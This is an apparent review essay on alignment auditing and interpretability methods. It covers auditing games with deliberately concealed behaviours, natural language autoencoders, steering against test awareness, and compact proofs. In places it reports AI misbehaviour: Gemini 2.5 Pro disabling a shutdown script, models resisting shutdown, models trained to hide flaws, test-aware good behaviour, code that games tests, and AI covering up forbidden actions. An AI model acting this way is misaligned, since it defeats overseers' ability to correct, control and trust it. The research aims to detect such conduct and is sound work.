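Three of the four human teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that knows the answer cannot play again. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the teams with AI agents that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic warned that these rates may be unrepresentative because it had developed the agents on the same game.

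Interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning, but it is less clear what the interpretability tools added. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model but failed with one whose training data lacked the fictional documents. The SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents. Such a search would not help if the relevant documents were unknown or too rare for the SAE to learn latents for them.

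### Good tools that do not help the investigator

An audit of one model with one flaw is weak evidence about auditing in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, spread across 56 versions of the model. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

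Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on fictional documents that describe it. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to hide it. They used either ordinary fine-tuning on good evasive answers or a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. They report that KTO reduced the confession rate from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for models trained on conversations.

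An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model: the target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
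| User sampling, with a helper model: the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model: someone else writes the start of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| The last three tools, without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers at once. Without the helper, the agent used the tools badly or not at all, and it did not try text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. None of the three best tools uses the internals of the model being tested.

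SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target, though they helped in particular cases. On a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents pointed towards AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 using a helper model with prefilling, and in 14 of 16 using *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

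Tools that read or change activations helped with some target models and hurt with others, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained them. When the models learned the behaviour from documents and the concealment from ordinary fine-tuning, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On the models trained with KTO, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. These drops are less certain, because the agent without extra tools had only 224 runs on each type of model, so chance could shift its rate by two or three points.

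Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent. In one test, a language model saw a tool's output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge who knew the hidden behaviour decided whether the output was strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

In one example, the target model writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE returned latents about the input and output formats of programming competitions. A judge who knew the answer would easily see that these were relevant, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the behaviour. In another example, Petri's summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

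Tools can also lead agents to neglect better strategies. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. Targets steered towards honesty often reported problems they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

When designing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues relied on the tests without an agent as proxies for usefulness in an audit, because full audits took too much compute to repeat for every design choice. Audits by an agent are in turn a proxy for audits by people or by better agents. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is an old and fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well.

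### Translating activations into text

An investigator who gets a list of latents still has to work out what they mean together. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) avoids this by describing an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on several Claude models. Each NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ of a few hundred tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the squared error:

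$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to a small error.

At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained both parts of the NLA on these guesses, which gave an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised the explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8.

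In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The NLA's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation changed the rhyme about half the time.

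#### Why reconstruction does not make the text true

The reconstructor learns which activation usually goes with a text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "this is about dogs" for every passage about baking, and "this is about baking" for every passage about dogs. The reconstructor can learn to map the first sentence to a baking activation and the second to a dog activation. The reconstruction error is then as low as if both sentences were true, so the training objective doesn't favour correcting them.

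Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a related problem, in which the verbaliser encodes information in the wording of its texts rather than their meaning. Paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relies on what the texts mean. This does not rule out swapped meanings, as in the example of dogs and baking, because paraphrasing and translation preserve a text's meaning whether or not it is true.

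*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this possibility with two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's best guesses, as usual, and the other from false statements that Claude had to write about each passage.

| Starting guesses | Explained variance before reconstruction training | Explained variance at the end | Share of plausible claims before | Share at the end |
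|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though more than 99% of its claims were implausible. Training on reconstruction hardly corrected the second NLA, and it made the ordinary NLA's claims less truthful than they had been at the start.

The false statements may have worked because they were partly true. Claude still tended to quote the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each explanation, which covers that word, reached an explained variance of 0.67. The false details may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn. In a more encouraging test, Claude worked a love of Carthage into all of its starting guesses. Training removed nearly all of this praise, presumably because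 it takes up space without adding information about the activation.

Larger NLAs make fewer false claims. For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract claims about the input text and check them. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% about named things and 24% about details. The Opus NLA's explained variance was 0.61, lower than the 0.70 of the NLA for Qwen, which was far less truthful. The judges and models differ, but a better reconstruction does not guarantee more truthful text.

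Most of the false claims were related to the passage. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA might name a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens, and deleting them worsened the reconstruction more, though this second effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and distrust isolated details. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

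All of these checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can read. Investigators want to use NLAs to learn what the model is thinking, but they cannot check claims about its thinking in the same way, and the error rate for those claims could be higher or lower.

#### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave NLAs to agents in the hidden-objective game. The NLA and a new SAE were trained only on generic text, without the fictional documents. When agents had no access to the target's training data, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a success rate of 12% to 15% with an NLA and under 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE yielded latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

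A typical successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the texts the NLA produced for that answer. Some of these texts described adding chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The NLA was not trained on the fictional documents, but it started as a copy of a model that was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA's training brought out information already in the copy.

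The choice of layer favoured the NLA in this test. It read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same target had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know the answer has no hint about which layer to read, and the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in their main evaluations read the later one.

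The NLA mattered less when agents could search the training data. Agents limited to the pretraining data, which contained the fictional documents, did well without an NLA, and adding one gave no benefit. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from later training and searched there. The NLA helped these agents.

A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for a single audit, but audits can be repeated. If runs were independent, ten runs at 13% would include at least one correct report about 75% of the time. However, the auditor would also have eight or nine wrong reports and no answer key to show which reports were correct.

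Anthropic has used NLAs in audits of two Claude models before release, but tries to confirm the findings with other methods before fully trusting them. It also considers NLAs too compute-intensive for large-scale monitoring during training. However, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that more of a model's thinking may happen without appearing in its written reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

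### Planted flaws and natural ones

The main objection to auditing games is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a finding that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas a flaw that emerges over the whole of training might be spread more widely.

In their own results, success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and their concealment from ordinary fine-tuning. On models that had learned from conversations and were then trained with KTO, the rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Agents using text completion with a helper model found the behaviour in 82.6% of audits of the document-trained KTO models, which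 almost never disclosed it when asked. Those models had learned the behaviour from raw text, so having them continue raw text may have made it easy to elicit. A natural flaw need not come from a source that suits the tool so well.

Varying the training method shows that a tool's success on one kind of planted flaw may not carry over to another, but it cannot show which kind is most like a natural flaw. The agents also knew that every model had something to find. In a later blind game, Anthropic gave a human auditor and an AI agent three models trained to sabotage work and two harmless ones, so neither auditor could assume that a given model was flawed. The sabotaging models did not try to hide the sabotage, so the game tests only whether an audit catches basic cases.

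Some evidence comes from flaws that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's texts mentioned Russian well before the user's question contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in transcripts that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They suspected that the training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. Retraining the model without that data would be a stronger test of whether it caused the problem.

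This flaw arose naturally, but anyone could see that the answer was in Russian. The NLA helped explain a visible problem, while the auditing games require finding one. Researchers can measure how many flaws an audit misses only by planting them, so successes like this don't show how many other flaws the audit missed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a compromise for cases where nobody can observe the answer. They could not directly check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, but they could change the situation in ways that should make it more or less suspicious. The NLA's texts mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. Anthropic reports such mentions for 26% of problems in a common coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations on its website. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the rate in the expected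 direction, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it.

This shows that the readings respond to something related to suspicion, but not how often they are right. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had read only 50 random tokens from answers several thousand tokens long. If the suspicion showed in 20 tokens out of 4,000, a sample that size would include at least one of them only about 22% of the time. Sampling can't fully explain the result, because the NLA's texts did not mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to the words that expressed it.

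## Choosing research by downstream tasks, and the objections

In December 2025, nine months after cutting back its SAE research, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a general policy for choosing research, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). In it, the team gives up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks and proposes judging methods by whether they help with a task that matters.

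A researcher starts from the final goal, which for this team is that artificial general intelligence turns out well for people. That goal is too distant to work on directly, so the researcher picks a *North Star*, a nearer goal that would contribute to it, such as keeping future models from realising that someone is testing them. Nobody can experiment on future models yet, so the researcher also picks a *proxy task*, one they can score on today's models. The task is a good choice only if success at it would make the researcher believe that the North Star is closer.

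The researcher then starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, linear probes and reading the model's written reasoning. The researcher tries new or complicated methods only when these fail, and the new methods must outperform the simple ones.

The policy came from the team's experience with SAEs. For much of 2024, the team tried to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team now thinks it learned little in the first six months and far more once it tried SAEs on tasks. Under the policy, a misleading legibility score does less harm because no decision depends on it. But the policy still assumes that progress on the proxy task reflects progress toward the North Star.

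In one investigation, the team used simple methods to study a model's behaviour and never needed to look at its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that, according to its instructions, would shut down before the model had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.

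Nanda and colleagues also leave room for curiosity-driven research, but they recommend a time limit, often two weeks, after which the researcher looks for a task that can confirm the findings. The task can be as simple as correctly predicting what an intervention will do.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its awareness of tests

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on the usual tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. More realistic tests were hard to produce because the model could also recognise text written by language models, which rules out most inexpensive ways of writing such tests.

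A team led by Jack Lindsey used steering instead, as Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. To find a direction for awareness of being tested, the team took the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of tests.

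This is good evidence that the 0% could not be trusted on its own, and that a very simple method can help with a real audit. SAEs did no better than this steering, although the DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would help with such an abstract concept.

The 8% is harder to interpret. The steering vector comes from the difference between two prompts, so it contains everything that differs between them. If talk of tests also makes the model more careful, subtracting the vector makes it less careful, whether or not it suspects a test. Nanda and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the vector contains concepts related to misalignment and causes the bad behaviour itself. They don't think this happened but consider it important to check. They also ask whether the vector might represent awareness of fiction rather than of tests. The true rate could also be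 above 8%, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness.

One check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length. If they also raise the misbehavior rate, the cause may be general damage to the model, but if they don't, the original vector could still contain the wrong concept. A stronger check would be to train a model to misbehave at a known rate when it does not suspect a test, then see whether steering recovers that rate.

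### When the task stops tracking the goal

Nobody knows Sonnet's true rate of misalignment, so a researcher who took a higher rate as a sign of better steering could choose a vector that makes the model misbehave. Nanda and colleagues accept that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". If 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark come with an admission, the detector catches 90% of the lies, but it would catch none from a model that lies without admitting it.

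They recommend that researchers keep looking for ways the task could diverge from the North Star, test on different data, and change the task when it does diverge. Critics reply that this leaves open who should check, how often, and what would reveal a divergence. The North Star can't be measured, so researchers can't compare the task with it directly.

Researchers can compare a downstream task with a second task that has different weaknesses and that nobody has used to tune the method. In the lie-detector example, a test set without admissions would expose the flaw. But someone has to think of that test set, and it stops being independent once researchers start choosing detectors by their scores on it.

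Success on a downstream task is also better evidence if the method was found without reference to that task. Nanda and colleagues mention SAE latents that seem to represent whether a model knows facts about a person or other entity. These latents turned out to affect whether the model says it doesn't know an answer. Nanda and colleagues note that a search for steering vectors with that effect could find many that produce it in uninformative ways. The latents were found without reference to the effect, so it is better evidence that they represent what they seem to.

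### Tools that work without explaining anything

Another objection is that the policy makes researchers compare tools that use a model's internals with *black-box* methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. Work on internals takes more effort, so it often loses the comparison. The policy may therefore favor projects that improve a score, even if nobody learns from them how the model works.

The Sonnet example fits this description. Nanda and colleagues themselves classify it as using a model's internals for control rather than for understanding. They reply that the aim is safety, and that it doesn't matter whether the method that works counts as interpretability. They also found that methods that use internals are not inherently more rigorous than methods that don't, since both can mislead. When a project aims at understanding, its task can be to make predictions that would fail if the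 explanation were wrong, so the policy does not require every explanation to improve a safety score.

The objection matters more if black-box methods stop working. A tool that only matches reading a model's reasoning today could be the best one available if future models stop writing their reasoning down. To make the comparison fairer to such tools, Nanda and colleagues suggest imitating the study of a superhuman model by letting only a weaker model, and not the researchers, read the current model's outputs. This would weaken many baselines, so a tool that loses the ordinary comparison might win this one.

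### Research that pays off late

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that researchers can almost never say in advance how a major discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, and a rule that favours work with a visible benefit within ten years might have discouraged them. Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements.

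*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which understanding models proved useful. For example, researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue patterns from earlier in the text, and this later led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. But a list of successes doesn't show how much other research produced nothing useful, and several of the improvements are in performance rather than safety.

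Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. But they think most people in the field already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the field would gain more if the next researcher to choose a project chose a pragmatic one. They admit that it is hard to tell how many people really work on complete reverse-engineering. They also allow a researcher to continue past the two-week limit if the decision is deliberate.

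### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led the study of GPT-4's SAE, defended the ambitious goal in the same month, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which reveals mistaken assumptions all at once. Full understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. Gao also expects future systems to look very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

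Gao argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured, and he points to two kinds of test. One replaces activations with predictions from their descriptions, and the other replaces everything outside a proposed circuit. He says every existing method scored zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have plenty of room to improve before they need to worry about exhausting the metrics. Tigges and colleagues have since made some progress on a weaker version for single neurons.

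Gao's evidence that the field is advancing is that the circuits used to explain model behaviours have become much smaller. A 2022 circuit for completing a sentence with the right name had more than two dozen attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and the account did not attempt to explain the model's other neurons. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is uneven because his team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the older work studied an existing model. Gao thinks the techniques could probably be extended to existing models.

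One commenter doubted that full understanding of a model is possible. A model contains a great deal of detail about the world, and answering a question about the model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network. If the goal is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious rather than pragmatic.

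Another commenter supported Gao because pragmatic methods may have a limit. If developers use a signal of bad behaviour to change a model, they also reward the model for hiding that signal. A deeper understanding of the model might let them correct the cause instead, and might be harder for the model to evade.

Cammarata has since offered a different reason for optimism, arguing in an essay that networks were never as tangled as researchers thought. In the original version of the image classifier InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. This is striking if it holds up, but it still measures only how easy the neurons are to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside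 the leading labs knows whether such results apply to the labs' unpublished language model architectures.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, two years after much of the field had concentrated on SAEs, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but that over the past year it had moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

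One reason to choose interpretability research by downstream tasks is that current models already cause problems that need explaining. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act that way. Researchers also want to catch misaligned behaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will affect later models.

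Another reason is that outputs and written reasoning may become less informative, in which case a comparison with today's black-box methods would undervalue tools that read activations. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

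The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It has not simply adopted DeepMind's policy, because it still does some basic research on how models think and generalise from training, including descriptions at different levels of abstraction. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2025 that Lindsey found objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research.

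An investigation of a real incident is also harder to score than a proxy task. Researchers can check whether changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour, but they have no record of the model's actual reasoning to compare with their account.

### Scoring an explanation by a proof

Some proposals measure understanding directly, rather than by its usefulness. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation into a proof that a model's accuracy is at least some value $b$. They score the explanation by the proof's length and by $b/\bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the true accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof with $b$ close to $\bar{s}$.

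They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running a model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is very long and, like the SAE that copies the model's coordinates, requires no understanding of the model.

The explanation is that the models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. On average, a number got about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The proofs use different amounts of this explanation:

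| Proof | What it relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | The model's division into separate paths, and the unimportance of the numbers' order | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic without one step | As above, but with a cruder way of adding two parts of the model | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

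The cubic proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. This is enough because attention produces a weighted average, so a model that gives the right answer with each smaller number separately also gives it when several appear together.

The last two rows show how understanding can tighten a guarantee with a proof of about the same length. Suppose the correct answer wins by a margin that is the sum of two parts. One input number determines whether the parts are 10 and about 0, or 0 and about 10. Another input number raises or lowers the second part by up to 1, so the true worst margin is 9. A proof that finds the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + (−1) = −1 and cannot guarantee that the answer is right. A researcher who knows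 that the second part depends mostly on the first number can move the second part's average for each value of that number into the first part. The first part is then always 10, the remainder is at least −1, and the guaranteed margin is 9.

The proof must assume that anything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. This makes the test demanding, but it is also the main obstacle to using it on larger models. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. For example, 100 independent errors of 0.1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 1, but a proof without information about their signs must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work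 might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

Researchers can also use the method to choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as rearrangements of five objects. Its new explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier ones. Writing a proof can also require researchers to fill a gap in an explanation. The early account of the small transformer that learned modular addition described its algorithm but not how one layer carried out the necessary step. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that layer as a form of numerical integration and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

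*Evaluating Explanations* values compact proofs because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly, and because precise explanations allow tighter bounds. But compact proofs apply only to behaviour that someone can define formally, which is easy for "outputs the largest number" but not for "does not deceive the user". The models in the main experiment had only one layer, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

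### Whether a number supports the claim

Most interpretability papers report a score and make a claim about what the model does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating that claim as a statistical estimate, which needs a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives. Part of this approach is comparing results with null models.

Another part is *identifiability*, meaning that the data could in principle single out one explanation. In the example of pigs and mammals, two different dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. More activations of the same kind would never show which dictionary the model uses, so a perfect reconstruction score doesn't justify the claim that the SAE has found the model's features. Other evidence, such as the effect of changing one latent, might justify it.

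In one neuroscience study, a dead salmon seemed to have brain activity because the researchers tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, if someone tests 65,000 latents for a link with deception, and each irrelevant latent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, about 65 will pass by chance.

*Reverse inference* means inferring a mental state from brain activity, such as concluding that a person is afraid because a certain brain region is active. That region may be active for other reasons. Suppose a model's latent is active on 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Only about 8% of the answers that activate the latent are deceptive. Even if both rates came from a careful experiment, it would usually be wrong to conclude that the model is deceiving us because the latent is active.

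### What each proposal tests and costs

The proposals test different links between a method and a safety decision:

| Proposal | Link it tests | What it leaves untested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy task with simple baselines | From a method to success at a checkable task | Whether the task tracks the goal | A new task for each goal, and a serious attempt with every simple method |
| Replacing activations with predictions | From descriptions to what the model needs | Whether the descriptions help anyone decide | Predictions for a very large number of activations |
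| Compact proof | From an explanation to the model's behaviour on all permitted inputs | Whether the defined behaviour is the one that matters | Expert work on each kind of model, so far only very small ones |
| Statistical checks | From a score to the claim based on it | Whether a true claim is useful | Repeated analyses on null models and new data |

Statistical checks are usually the best place to start, because they can rule out a claim before anyone builds a task around it. Of the four, only proxy tasks show whether another method would have done the job as well. They are also the most practical choice for large models, since nobody can yet write a compact proof for a model that size.

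Gao's argument for understanding is about whether results on today's models will hold for future ones, which a proxy task cannot test. Researchers could test part of the argument with two sets of safety methods that work equally well on a current model, one with a mechanistic explanation of why each method works and one without. Before the next generation of models arrives, they would record when they expect each method to fail. If Gao is right, their predictions should be more accurate for the explained methods.
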